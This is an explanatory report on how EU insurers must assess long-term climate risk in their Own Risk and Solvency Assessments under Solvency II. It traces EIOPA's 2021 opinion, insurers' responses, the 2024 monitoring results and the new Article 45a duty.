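# Climate change scenarios in insurers' own risk assessments as a precedent for emerging risks

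## How insurers assess their own risks, and why climate change fits badly

Nearly every insurer in the European Union must regularly, normally once a year, assess the risks it faces and the capital it needs to bear them, and report the result to its national supervisor. This Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is part of Solvency II, the EU's law on the capital, governance and supervision of insurers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates the national supervisors' work. Since EIOPA published an opinion on the subject in 2021, supervisors have pressed insurers to include climate scenarios that reach decades ahead. A directive adopted in November 2024 makes this a legal duty from January 2027 for insurers with material exposure to climate risk.

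Climate change is hard to assess under Solvency II, which works best for losses that could occur within a year and that an insurer can estimate from experience. Most of the losses that climate change may cause an insurer meet neither condition.

### The balance sheet and the one-year capital requirement

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. In between, it invests the money in bonds, shares, property and loans. It values these assets on the Solvency II balance sheet at the price a knowledgeable, willing buyer would pay. Its liabilities include technical provisions, the estimated cost of its promises to policyholders. *Directive 2009/138/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009), the founding text of Solvency II, divides technical provisions into a best estimate and a risk margin. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of all future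 payments in and out, discounted to today's money at risk-free interest rates. The risk margin is roughly the extra sum another insurer would want for taking over the promises, since it would have to hold capital against them until it had paid the last claim.

An insurer's own funds are the capital it can lose before policyholders suffer. Their core is the insurer's assets minus its liabilities, plus certain subordinated debts. For example, a hypothetical insurer with assets of €1,000 million, technical provisions of €800 million and no other debts has own funds of €200 million.

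The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the amount of own funds the insurer must hold. It is set at the smallest amount for which the probability of losing more than that amount of own funds over the next 12 months is no more than 0.5%, so the insurer should expect a larger loss in only one year out of 200. Suppose the invented insurer's SCR is €125 million. Its solvency ratio, own funds divided by SCR, is then 160%. If a stormy year added €60 million in claims and a fall in bond prices cost another €40 million, its own funds would halve to €100 million and the ratio would fall to 80%, below the legal requirement of 100%.

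Insurers compute the SCR with a standard formula or with an internal model that the supervisor has approved. The calculation covers underwriting risk (the risk that claims cost more than the insurer assumed), falls in the value of investments, defaults by debtors and operational failures. It includes only quantifiable risks, and only existing policies and those the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months. Its operational component excludes reputational risk and the risk of bad strategic decisions.

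### Whose view the ORSA records

Insurers must manage risks that the SCR leaves out or only partly captures, and they assess these in the ORSA. Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council directive requires them to assess their overall solvency needs, given their own risk profile and strategy; whether they meet the capital rules continuously, not just on the reporting date; and how far their risks depart from the assumptions behind the SCR. The assessment must cover short- and long-term risks, including some the insurer does not yet face but could.

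The insurer writes its own ORSA. Risk managers and actuaries usually do most of the work, but the board is responsible for it. In its *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since 2016, EIOPA expects the board to steer the assessment and challenge the results. The board also has to know about every material risk, including those that cannot be quantified. The insurer then produces an internal report for the relevant staff and another for the national supervisor. The supervisor's report is not public, so policyholders and investors do not see it.

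The ORSA sets out an insurer's own view of its risks, and EIOPA leaves the choice of method to the insurer. But EIOPA (2013) wrote in an explanatory text that a firm cannot simply rely on the regulatory capital requirement being adequate for its business. Actuaries preparing for the new regime understood the lack of detailed rules as deliberate. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *Report of the ORSA Working Party* (2012) explained it as a way to make companies take responsibility, and quoted a presenter's remark that "risk management is not the same as compliance". As a result, two similar insurers can submit very different documents, which makes them harder for a supervisor to compare.

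The ORSA does not set a capital requirement either. A pessimistic assessment does not by itself raise the SCR, and a supervisor who wants the insurer to hold more capital has to use separate powers. This probably makes it easier for insurers to be candid, but it also means that a bland assessment has no automatic financial consequence.

### Physical and transition risk

Climate change exposes insurers to physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk is the risk of loss from the effects of a changing climate, whether single events such as floods, storms and heatwaves or slow changes such as rising seas. Transition risk is the risk of loss from the move to a low-carbon economy, through new policies, new technology, changes in what customers and investors want, or lawsuits.

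Physical and transition risk can each affect both an insurer's assets and its liabilities. EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) lists many examples. Physical risk raises liabilities when more frequent floods lead to more claims on household policies, and it lowers the value of assets when the sea threatens buildings the insurer owns in a coastal city. Transition risk is easiest to see in assets. For example, a higher carbon tax cuts the value of an insurer's shares in energy or mining companies. Transition risk can also lead to claims, because an insurer that sold liability cover to a company's directors may have to pay if investors sue them for failing to prepare for climate change.

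Life and health insurers also face physical risk. Heatwaves have killed about 300,000 people in Europe since 2000, around 97% of deaths there from extreme weather and climate events, according to an EIOPA report of September 2026 covered in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Assicurazioni*. In extreme scenarios, heat deaths could reach levels comparable to those of the pandemic. Higher mortality means more claims for a firm that sells life cover but fewer payments for one that pays annuities, so the same summer can raise one insurer's liabilities and lower another's.

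### Forecasts, stress tests and scenario analyses

People in the industry use several words for looking ahead, and not always consistently. The differences matter for everything that follows.

The best estimate in insurers' technical provisions is a forecast, a statement of what will probably happen. It assigns a probability to each outcome, and insurers must regularly compare it with actual claims and correct their methods when the two keep diverging.

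A stress test measures how much damage an insurer can take. The insurer applies a severe shock, which it need not expect to happen, to today's balance sheet and checks what is left of its own funds. EIOPA describes one insurer that tested itself against a hurricane from the Baltic and flash floods within the same week. In a reverse stress test, the insurer starts from its own failure and looks for events bad enough to cause it. Using this method, another insurer arrived at four European windstorms in one year, with the fourth striking after its reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) had run out, combined with a reinsurer's default and a financial crisis.

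In scenario analysis, insurers estimate how a specified future would affect them, without claiming that this future is likely. The analysis usually covers many years, during which the insurer keeps selling policies, changes its prices and moves its investments. Its purpose is to show the board whether the insurer's strategy would still work. EIOPA calls such an exercise a "what if" analysis and expects less precision from it than from the short-term calculations behind the SCR. One insurer, for instance, modelled its investments from 2018 to 2033 under scenarios with 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C of warming.

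Stress tests and scenario analyses overlap. EIOPA allows insurers to apply a future climate event to their current balance sheet, so that they do not have to project it decades ahead, and this is in effect a stress test based on a climate scenario. The distinction between scenarios and forecasts matters more, because a board that mistakes a scenario for a forecast will either dismiss it as improbable or trust its numbers too much.

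An emerging risk is a new or changing risk for which past losses are a poor guide. Cyberattacks count because they are fairly new to insurers, and floods count where the risk shifts with the climate. Supervisors must have the means to evaluate the emerging risks that insurers report, and under guidance that EIOPA (2026) revised in February, they now have to include sustainability, IT and cyber risks in their reviews. An insurer can also list a risk as emerging and put off assessing it. Before the 2021 opinion, many insurers described climate change in general terms in the "emerging risks" part of their ORSA, without assessing how it would affect them.

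### Where climate change does not fit

Much of the damage from climate change builds over decades. The SCR covers one year, and the ORSA has in practice covered the insurer's planning period of three to five years. For climate purposes, EIOPA counts 5 to 10 years as the short term, 30 years as the medium term and 80 years as the long term. If an insurer's flood claims grow by 2% a year, no annual calculation will show an alarming change, but claims will be 81% higher after 30 years.

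Insurers renew most property policies every year, so in the short term they can respond to worsening floods by raising prices. Over decades, however, higher prices drive customers away, reinsurance grows scarce, and some places may become uninsurable. The insurer then loses the business itself, which a one-year measure of capital does not capture. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), the 2024 amendment to Solvency II, states in its recitals that climate risks are hard to quantify or materialise over a longer period than the SCR covers, and that the ORSA can take better account of them. Other climate risks can cause losses within months, for example when a government announces a carbon tax or investors change their minds about oil companies.

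Past claims are also misleading. Actuaries normally estimate the cost of a flood portfolio from its past claims, and insurers may base even their adverse scenarios on those records. In one adverse scenario in EIOPA's collection, claims rose gradually over eight years to their average for 2016 to 2018, a period of severe floods. The figures below show how far this approach can go wrong for river flooding in two neighbouring countries. They come from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as cited in EIOPA's opinion, and give the expected annual damage to the whole economy in millions of euros, assuming the economy stays at its present size.

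| | Now | 1.5°C | 2°C | 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 252 | 292 | 437 | 659 |
| Sweden | 228 | 420 | 780 | 1,544 |

An insurer that loses an average of 5 a year on flood policies in Finland and the same in Sweden would have two equally costly portfolios on its own records. To estimate the effect of warming, EIOPA multiplies the present loss by the ratio of future to present damage. At 3°C the Finnish loss becomes 5 × 659 ÷ 252, or about 13, and the Swedish one 5 × 1,544 ÷ 228, or about 34. The method is rough because it assumes that the insurer's losses change in proportion to those of the whole economy, but it reveals a difference that doesn't appear in the claims history. The legally required regular comparison of best estimates with experience would also reveal this difference, but only after the higher losses had begun.

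The third difficulty is that the outcome depends on policy that governments have not yet made. The speed at which they cut emissions determines much of the transition risk and, with a long delay, much of the physical risk. The cost of a given flood depends on how well they build flood defences. The EU has adopted its climate target for 2040, but the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Europe’s choices for the decade ahead* (2026), published in December, lists the review of the EU's carbon market and a proposed law on climate resilience among the decisions still open. The EU has also committed to climate neutrality by 2050, in line with 1.5°C of warming. Yet in October Ainger (2026), in *EU Wants Countries to Draw Up Plans to Deal With Warming*, reported that the EU would propose obliging member states to prepare for 3°C. It is sensible to prepare for more warming than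 the target, but these two figures don't tell an insurer how likely either outcome is. Insurers need such probabilities to calculate a probability-weighted average, and although statisticians can estimate how often a river floods, they have no comparable record for estimating how a parliament will vote in 2038.

That leaves scenario analysis, which doesn't need them, and the ORSA as the document to put it in. It is less clear whether the combination works. If supervisors prescribe the scenarios in detail, they may get uniform reports that no board has thought about, which was the worry behind the remark that the Irish actuaries quoted. They may get only a paragraph under "emerging risks" if they prescribe little. The same disagreement arose in a 2026 consultation, when EIOPA proposed to delete about 83 Solvency II guidelines, some of them on the ORSA, partly on the grounds that good practice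 was already established. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, summarised the reply of Europe's actuarial association as saying that consistent practice "may be a product of the guideline's existence".

EIOPA wants insurers to use ORSA results in capital management, business planning and product design, and that is a reasonable test of whether an insurer has taken a risk seriously. A supervisor can require an insurer to write about floods in 2060, but can a legal or supervisory requirement also make the insurer assess that risk seriously enough to change what it does?

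## The 2021 EIOPA opinion and how insurers responded

Supervisors' attempt to make insurers assess distant climate risks began in August 2018, when the European Commission asked EIOPA whether Solvency II took enough account of climate change. The question mainly concerned how insurers value assets and liabilities, and the SCR's charges for falling markets and natural catastrophes. The Commission was preparing a report on the directive, due by the start of 2021, so EIOPA's answer could have led to a capital requirement with a longer horizon or heavier charges on carbon-intensive investments.

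EIOPA's *Opinion on Sustainability within Solvency II* (2019) did not recommend changing capital charges, because EIOPA wanted proof of a difference in risk first. For listed shares, it found no meaningful difference between sustainable companies and others, though it wanted data from more than one economic cycle before drawing conclusions. For bonds and property, the data were not detailed enough. EIOPA accepted that the SCR cannot fully capture the medium- and long-term effects of climate change, but it wanted to keep the one-year horizon. It said insurers should use scenario analysis for those effects and build it into their risk management and their ORSA.

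Part of the reasoning was that property insurers can adjust their prices every year and soon know what a storm has cost them. After the windstorm Kyrill in 2007, they had paid on average 93% of the final claims within 12 months. But insurers cannot reprice long-term investments this way. EIOPA noted that market participants tended to believe they had 10 to 20 years to adapt their portfolios. That belief gave them little reason to examine transition risk now, even though asset prices could fall suddenly.

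Insurers mostly considered climate risk in the business where they already paid claims. The French supervisor surveyed 138 insurers in autumn 2018. Of those that sold natural catastrophe cover, 93% took physical risk into account in that business, but only 30% of all the insurers surveyed analysed its possible effect on their investments. Many insurers that answered EIOPA's request for information said that transition risk would not apply to them, or that they could not specify its effect.

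### From the draft to the final text

EIOPA addressed its 2019 opinion to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, so it had no direct effect on insurers. EIOPA also thought that insurers needed a consistent set of scenario parameters, which it had not yet defined. On 5 October 2020 it published a draft of a second opinion, addressed to national supervisors, and invited comments until 5 January 2021. The *Consultation Paper on draft Opinion* (2020) contained 12 questions, including whether the draft struck the right balance between common expectations and each insurer's freedom to assess its own risks. The industry federation Insurance Europe replied that insurers should decide for themselves whether to run scenario analyses.

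EIOPA published the final opinion on 19 April 2021. It kept the core of the draft, including the two temperature scenarios, and changed several other points, mostly in favour of insurers with little exposure or experience.

| | Draft, October 2020 | Final opinion, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term horizon | Decades may be appropriate | The same, with examples of 5–10, 30 and 80 years |
| Insurers that find climate risk immaterial | Explain the conclusion | Explain the conclusion, and then skip the long-term scenarios |
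| Long-term calculations | Simpler methods allowed | Simpler methods allowed, with lower precision and, if justified, updates less than once a year |
| Insurers new to the subject | Build capacity with the help of the industry's expertise in catastrophe modelling | Start with a largely qualitative analysis |
| Pace of improvement | Systematic | Systematic, in proportion to the insurer's climate exposures |

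As the fourth row shows, EIOPA's draft said that insurers' "abundant expertise" in catastrophe modelling would help them, but the final text left this out. The change was probably realistic. A catastrophe model estimates the damage a storm does to insured buildings and can't estimate the effect of a carbon price on a bond portfolio. Small insurers also often buy their catastrophe models from outside firms.

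### What legal force the opinion has

EIOPA addressed its 2021 opinion to national supervisors, and in most of the provisions it tells them what they "should expect" of insurers. An insurer that ignores these expectations therefore does not breach the opinion, and a supervisor that objects has to base the objection on Solvency II.

EIOPA could have issued guidelines, which are a stronger instrument. It can address them to insurers as well as supervisors. EIOPA's *Supervisory Convergence tools* explains that both must "make every effort to comply with them", although guidelines are not binding. EIOPA mentions no such duty for opinions, though it calls them a very powerful tool for bringing supervisors into line with each other. According to its overview of its legal instruments, it uses opinions of this kind when supervisors' practices diverge because they interpret the same rules differently.

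The rules in this case were the directive's existing requirement to assess long-term risks and EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, which ask for a medium- or long-term perspective as appropriate. EIOPA concluded that its opinion was "only confirming and clarifying existing EU legislation". In the same annex, EIOPA said it expected insurers to need more risk staff, outside services and complex models. It did not estimate these costs directly but was confident that the benefits would most likely outweigh them.

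EIOPA's clarification was costly because insurers had interpreted "long term" as their planning period of three to five years, while EIOPA now interpreted it as decades. Insurers could defend the shorter interpretation because the 2009 directive does not specify a number of years. The directive adopted in 2024 settles the question for insurers with material climate exposure.

EIOPA also cited two of its ORSA guidelines in support of the opinion. In 2026 it shortened the guidelines, a change that takes effect on 30 January 2027 according to Hadjistyllis. The shortening could remove the two it cited, but this would barely weaken the opinion, because the duty to look at long-term risks comes from the directive.

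An insurer has good reasons to follow the opinion even though it isn't binding. Its supervisor reads its ORSA every year and approves its internal model, if it has one, so few insurers will want a dispute over a chapter on climate. The supervisors, in turn, knew that EIOPA would start monitoring them two years after publication.

### The steps an insurer should take

The opinion sets out a sequence of steps, from identifying climate risks to improving the analysis each year. The steps can be illustrated with a hypothetical insurer that sells household policies in a river valley and has invested part of the premiums in bonds issued by a coal-burning electricity company.

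The insurer first identifies the physical and transition risks it faces, and can then translate each into the risk categories it already uses. Floods in the valley are an underwriting risk, and a carbon tax that weakens the electricity company is a market risk. If repeated disasters weaken the reinsurer, the insurer has a credit risk, and if homeowners stop buying cover because it has become too expensive, it has a strategic risk. EIOPA provides two long tables of examples to help with this, including some that a flood specialist would be unlikely to think of, such as a marine insurer that loses business because the world ships less oil and gas.

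Next the insurer decides which of these risks are material. A risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the ORSA, meaning the board and the relevant staff. EIOPA expects the insurer to both describe and measure the risks. The insurer can measure physical exposure by the location of the houses it insures, and transition exposure by the carbon footprint of its investments. It has to consider future conditions, because a street that is safe from floods today may flood once the sea has risen. If it concludes that climate risk is immaterial, it must explain how it reached that conclusion.

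The insurer then runs scenarios for the material risks. EIOPA expects at least two long-term ones "where appropriate": one in which warming stays below 2°C, preferably at or below 1.5°C, and one in which it exceeds 2°C. According to the opinion, staying below 2°C would take larger yearly emission cuts than any in the past century, even during deep recessions, and would leave 70–80% of proven fossil fuel reserves unused. That would lower the value of the electricity company's bonds. If warming goes well above 2°C, the insurer's main problem is more likely to be flood claims in the valley. The insurer can also use one scenario as a reference for the other.

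The insurer can choose a different pair of scenarios if that suits its exposures better, and it can write its own or adapt published ones. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, had released its first set in June 2020. The results might lead the valley insurer's board to discuss whether to stay in the valley, sell elsewhere as well, or replace the bonds as they mature.

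The insurer lists its material climate exposures in its ORSA report to the supervisor and explains how it judged them. It also gives the methods and main assumptions of its analysis, the results in words and numbers, and its conclusions. EIOPA expects the report to be consistent with what the insurer publishes about climate elsewhere. This is a useful check because an insurer that describes climate change to investors as a major threat will find it hard to tell its supervisor that the risk is immaterial.

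Finally, an insurer new to this analysis may describe its long-term scenarios mainly in words, but supervisors should expect its quantitative analysis to grow in scope and sophistication over time. EIOPA published guidance on applying the scenarios in 2022, partly to lower the cost for small and mid-sized insurers.

The sequence depends heavily on the materiality step. An insurer that finds climate risk immaterial and gives its reasons does not have to run long-term scenarios, so a lenient judgement there saves it most of the work. The last steps are also vague. The results should "inform" strategy, but EIOPA did not say what a board should do after a bad result.

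### What insurers were doing before

Before drafting the opinion, EIOPA checked how many insurers already used climate scenarios in their ORSAs. National supervisors in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area reviewed the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers. These insurers made up about three quarters of those under Solvency II and more than 80% of the market, measured by premiums in non-life insurance and by assets in life insurance. The supervisors reported that 13% of the ORSAs referred to climate scenarios. EIOPA called this an upper limit because many supervisors had also counted ORSAs that only mentioned or assessed climate risk without running a scenario.

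Of the analyses supervisors found, 58% were purely qualitative, 20% were quantitative and 22% combined the two. If these analyses came from the same 219 ORSAs, only about 90 insurers, or roughly 5% of the sample, had quantified climate risk. Most of the quantitative analyses covered a period of one to five years or didn't specify one. Nearly all covered only the insurer's existing business, and few considered how physical risk could affect its investments.

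Many of the scenarios were hard to tell apart from the catastrophe tests that insurers run anyway. One insurer imagined a windstorm followed by floods and located its affected policies with a map of flood-prone sites in Portugal, drawn up by the local insurance association and academics. It assumed the loss of all household contents, 10% of property value and 5% of the value of motor vehicles. None of these assumptions depended on how much the climate warms. Another insurer started from RCP 8.5, a climate pathway with very high greenhouse gas concentrations. It raised its flood losses by 38%, its coastal flood losses by 82%, and the ratio of claims to premiums by 50% in some kinds of property cover. This is closer to what EIOPA later asked for, though EIOPA's summary gives no year for the increases.

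Insurers said they had not gone further because they lacked data on future physical risks, too many factors drove the result, and their ORSA looked only three to five years ahead. They were aware of the risk. The opinion cites a survey by the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of insurance supervisors, in which 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business. Only about 15–20% were planning or taking steps to publish climate information in line with the main international recommendations.

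In the qualitative analyses, supervisors recorded no explicit assessment of exposure to transition risk, yet many insurers described policies that kept them out of coal in their investments, and often in their underwriting too. They may have adopted these policies for reputational or ethical reasons, which don't require a scenario for 2050.

### The 2024 monitoring exercise

EIOPA carried out the promised monitoring in 2024 and published the findings on 23 July 2025. In its *Public Statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025), it described "a clear and very positive shift". Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSA and considered both physical and transition risk. Many used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked the assessment to defined management actions.

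EIOPA published no percentages for these findings, and the statement uses only "most", "many" and "a growing number". EIOPA's wording also varies on the main finding. EIOPA (2025) wrote in the accompanying announcement that most insurers in the exercise included climate risk *assessments*, while the statement uses the word *scenarios*. An insurer can assess its flood exposure without running a scenario, so the two phrases could describe quite different amounts of work.

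The results were weaker on consistency and use. Countries with comparable exposures reported different conclusions about whether climate risk was material, and EIOPA did not think that differences in insurers' risks fully justified the gap. It suspected that insurers were applying different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition, and thought that poor data probably contributed. This is disappointing because the opinion's formal purpose is to make supervisory practice more consistent. The divergence may also reflect how new the work is, since there were few results to compare when few insurers analysed climate risk.

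Long-term scenarios remained particularly difficult. Many insurers struggled to look beyond their usual ORSA horizon because they lacked data, the models were uncertain, and the analysis did not fit their business planning. EIOPA found that, as a result, the use of material climate risks in strategic decisions and capital planning was "still limited in some parts of the market". The evidence is mixed on whether the assessments change what insurers do. Some insurers have attached actions to their results, but EIOPA's statement gives no examples or count, and it does not separate actions that follow from long-term scenarios from those prompted by near-term risks such as next year's storms.

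Supervisors had also progressed unevenly. EIOPA asked them to follow up the unexplained differences and planned workshops for them to compare methods. In February 2026, EIOPA revised its guidelines on supervisory reviews. These give supervisors a firmer instruction to look at sustainability risks, because supervisors must make every effort to comply with guidelines. In July, EIOPA (2026) published the last of the legal instruments it had to write for the Solvency II review, so that the revised rules can apply from January 2027.

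### How much changed

The samples in the two surveys are not comparable enough to show that the use of climate scenarios rose from 13% of insurers to more than half.

| | Baseline survey | 2024 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of insurers covered | About 75% | About 26% |
| Share of market covered | More than 80% | About 85% |
| Climate scenarios in the ORSA | At most 13%, including bare mentions | "Most" |
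| Quantitative analysis | 42% of the analyses found | "Many" insurers |

In 2024 EIOPA sampled mainly large insurers. If 26% of insurers hold 85% of the market, the average insurer in the sample is about 16 times the size of the average insurer outside it. Large insurers have more staff and face more public scrutiny, so they were probably more likely to run climate scenarios in 2019 as well. EIOPA did not publish the baseline result by size, and its 2025 statement does not compare the same insurers at both dates.

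The change of sample seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. The baseline figures imply a total of about 2,240 insurers, so the later sample, at 26% of insurers, would be about 580. Even if all 219 insurers that referred to climate scenarios in the baseline were among those 580, their share of the group in 2019 would have been about 38%, which is still less than "most". This rough calculation assumes that the number of insurers stayed about the same and ignores the quarter of insurers that the first survey missed, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher. Among large insurers there was probably a real increase, though perhaps one much smaller than the headline rise.

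The 2024 exercise provides very little information about small insurers. The published figures establish only a minimum share of just over 13% of all insurers (just over half of 26%). The true share is presumably higher, but EIOPA acknowledged that it might need further work to assess smaller insurers.

### What caused the change

Insurers began to supply climate scenarios when supervisors began to ask for them, and the opinion is a plausible cause. But large insurers were also under other pressures at the time, some of which began before the opinion.

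Disclosure rules are probably the strongest rival explanation. In 2017 a task force set up by the Financial Stability Board recommended that companies publish information on their climate risks. The Commission built this into its 2019 reporting guidelines, in which it asked companies to describe how their strategy would fare in at least one scenario of 2°C or lower and one above 2°C. EIOPA took its own pair of scenarios from these guidelines, so an insurer could have included two temperature scenarios in its ORSA because of either the guidelines or EIOPA's opinion. The guidelines were non-binding, but they accompanied a reporting directive that covered large listed companies, banks, and insurers with more than 500 employees, and insurers of this kind dominate the 2024 sample.

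Insurers that expected a legal duty also had reason to start early. In June 2020 the Commission published a draft regulation that would require insurers to include sustainability risks in their risk management and ORSA. The final version has applied since August 2022 and, unlike an opinion, binds insurers directly. The amendment to Solvency II was also being prepared.

The influence of investors is harder to trace. The coal policies in the baseline survey suggest that the views of the public or investors were already affecting insurers before the 2021 opinion, but EIOPA did not ask insurers why they had adopted these policies. The severe floods in Germany and Belgium in July 2021, three months after the opinion appeared, may also have played a part. An insurer that had paid claims there had reason to assess flood risk without a supervisor's prompting. It is less clear that a flood would lead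 an insurer to model transition risk or conditions in 2050.

It is easier to credit the opinion with changing where insurers put the analysis. In the baseline survey, supervisors found that one of Europe's largest insurance groups used climate scenarios extensively in documents other than its ORSA. Its scenarios ran up to 2040 and ranged from well below 2°C of warming to 4°C, and it had estimated possible losses on investments in the energy sector. Disclosure rules gave such a group no reason to move this work into its ORSA, but a supervisor who followed the opinion would have asked for it there. The move matters because the board is responsible for the ORSA and the supervisor can question it. However, part of the measured rise may be analysis that insurers had already done for other readers.

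The existing data could help separate these causes. If the opinion contributed to the rise in scenario use, it should also have risen among insurers with 500 employees or fewer, which the reporting directive did not cover, and risen faster in countries where the supervisor adopted the opinion early. The 2024 exercise left out most small insurers, and the 2025 statement does not give results by country. EIOPA could answer much of the question by publishing the results by insurer size and country, along with the year each supervisor first asked its insurers for climate scenarios.

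## The legal duty in the amended Solvency II Directive

Article 45a of Solvency II imposes a legal duty to run long-term climate scenarios from 30 January 2027. The European Parliament and Council added the article in the amending directive of November 2024.

### How the duty became law

In July 2021, less than three months after EIOPA published its opinion, the European Commission promised to propose requiring insurers to analyse climate scenarios. It did so that September, in a wider review of Solvency II that also dealt with interest rates, long-term investment and lighter rules for small insurers. The draft already contained most of what is now Article 45a, including the pair of scenarios and a maximum interval of three years.

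National governments agreed their position in the Council in June 2022, and Parliament's economic affairs committee agreed its own in July 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December. Parliament approved the text in April 2024, and the Council followed in November. During the talks, lawmakers redefined the hotter scenario, which the Commission had set at 2°C or more. They also added a separate duty to write plans with targets for sustainability risks.

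The duty will apply five years and nine months after EIOPA's opinion appeared. By the time the directive was adopted, most of the mainly large insurers in EIOPA's 2024 exercise were already assessing climate risk in their ORSAs. This is a fair argument for issuing opinions, even though they are legally weak.

### What insurers must do under Article 45a

Every insurer must assess in its ORSA whether it has any material exposure to climate change risks, and must "demonstrate the materiality of its exposure". The sensible reading is that an insurer must show its reasoning whatever it concludes, as the opinion already expects. Read literally, though, the quoted phrase applies only to an insurer that has found its exposure material. Article 45a sets no threshold for materiality.

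An insurer with material exposure must then specify at least two long-term scenarios, including one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it is "significantly higher" than 2°C.

Next, the insurer analyses what each scenario would do to its business. "Business" is broader than "balance sheet" and can include effects such as the loss of customers who can no longer afford flood cover. The analysis must appear in the ORSA at regular intervals of no more than three years, depending on the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's climate risks. Because the Directive sets no date for the first analysis, a reluctant insurer could argue that its three years start in January 2027 and delay the analysis until late 2029, although it must specify its scenarios as soon as it finds its exposure material.

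The insurer must also review the scenarios themselves at least every three years and update them where necessary. In doing so it has to consider how the "tools and principles" behind its earlier scenarios performed. This is difficult because a scenario is not a forecast, and nobody can check in 2030 what an insurer assumed about 2060. The insurer can still check any assumption for which it already has real data. Suppose the river-valley insurer assumed that a metre of floodwater would cost it €30,000 per house, and a flood in 2029 costs it €42,000. It should then raise that assumption by 40% in every scenario that uses it. It can also compare the carbon prices it assumed for the first few years with the actual ones, or ask whether the board could use the results.

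### What changed from the opinion

| | 2021 opinion | Article 45a |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler scenario | Below 2°C, preferably 1.5°C or less | Below 2°C |
| Hotter scenario | Exceeds 2°C | Significantly higher than 2°C |
| Choice of a different pair | Allowed if it suits the insurer's exposures better | Not allowed, though the insurer can add scenarios |
| Frequency | Less than once a year if justified | At least every three years |
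| Review | The analysis should improve over time | At least every three years, considering how earlier tools performed |
| Small insurers | Simpler methods | Materiality assessment only |

Some of these changes make the duty lighter than the expectation it follows. The cooler scenario mainly tests exposure to transition risk, which tends to grow with the speed of emission cuts. An insurer can now test its coal bonds less severely by choosing a pathway that ends at 1.9°C, with slower cuts than one that ends at 1.5°C. But if governments delay and then cut emissions abruptly, a 1.9°C pathway could reduce the value of those bonds more than an orderly path to 1.5°C.

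The three-year limit may have a similar effect. The longest interval the law allows easily becomes normal practice, so insurers that had been running scenarios every year may decide that every third year is enough.

The amended Directive requires warming in the hotter scenario to be "significantly higher" than 2°C, which ensures that the two scenarios differ. Under the Commission's less strict draft, an insurer could have complied with one scenario at 1.9°C and another at 2°C, which would have given its board almost no useful information. The wording in the opinion, "exceeds 2°C", would have allowed scenarios almost as close together.

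### How much warming is "significantly higher"?

The directive gives no figure, but other EU documents point to about 3°C. The European Commission's *European Climate Resilience Law* (2026), proposed on 27 October, puts warming under current global commitments at around 2°C by 2050 and around 3°C by the end of the century. *European integrated framework for climate resilience* (2026), a September briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes a 3°C reference scenario as part of the planned law. The proposal concerns public authorities and doesn't define anything in Solvency II. Still, an insurer that stopped at 2.2°C would have to explain why it was preparing for less warming than the governments around it, while a figure of 2.5°C is arguable.

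The temperature an insurer chooses as "significantly higher" can make a large difference to its estimated losses. In the earlier flood example, the yearly loss would be about 17 at 2°C and 34 at 3°C on the Swedish portfolio, and about 9 and 13 on the Finnish one.

Insurers also have reason to test scenarios above 3°C. If current commitments lead to 3°C of warming, a 3°C scenario tests an insurer against roughly the expected outcome rather than a bad one. The directive also refers to global temperature, and Europe warms faster than the world as a whole. The European Commission, citing the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, expects average warming of 4 to 5°C in Europe. An insurer of European houses that added only 3°C to local temperatures would therefore understate the warming in its own scenario.

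Article 45a does not define "long-term" in years, but the Commission's dates also give the term a rough meaning. If the world reaches 2°C of warming only around 2050, a scenario with warming well above 2°C will normally have to run into the second half of the century.

### Small and non-complex insurers

A small and non-complex undertaking must assess whether its climate exposure is material, but it doesn't have to specify scenarios or analyse their impact. It can also carry out its whole ORSA every two years instead of annually.

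An insurer gets this status by notifying its supervisor that it meets the criteria, provided the supervisor doesn't object within two months, or four months for notifications in the first six months of the new rules. The insurer usually keeps the status until it has failed the criteria for two years in a row.

The main argument for the exemption is cost. A small insurer would probably buy its scenarios from consultants, and its board might learn little from them. The lawmakers also didn't expect small and non-complex insurers to matter for the EU's financial stability, and spared them a new audit requirement for that reason. But size is a poor guide to exposure. A small insurer whose customers all live in one river valley may depend more on the future climate than a large group with policies in 20 countries. Under the exemption, it could conclude that its exposure is material and still not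 have to analyse any scenarios.

The supervisor has limited power to ask for more. If the supervisor has serious concerns, it can request that a small insurer give up one or more of its exemptions. The directive defines serious concerns as a breach of the SCR or a risk of one within three months, ineffective governance, or a change in risk profile that could take the firm well outside the small-firm criteria. A heavy exposure to floods in 2060 does not meet this definition. A supervisor might argue that a board which finds a material risk and does nothing about it is not governing effectively, but this would be hard to argue against a firm that has done everything Article 45a requires.

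Insurers just above the limit can apply to their supervisor to use some of the lighter rules, but the directive does not let them apply for the exemption from climate scenarios.

Small insurers still have some other climate duties. Every insurer must now consider the wider economy in its ORSA, including climate change, pandemics and other mass-scale events. All insurers must also take account of the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks, and write the plans that lawmakers added as a requirement to the Commission's draft.

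### Plans with targets, and a public statement

Article 45a requires insurers to assess how climate change could affect them. Article 44(2b) also requires each insurer to develop plans for the financial risks it faces from sustainability factors over the short, medium and long term, and to monitor whether it carries them out. The plans must include quantifiable targets and cover the risks that arise as the economy adjusts to EU climate law.

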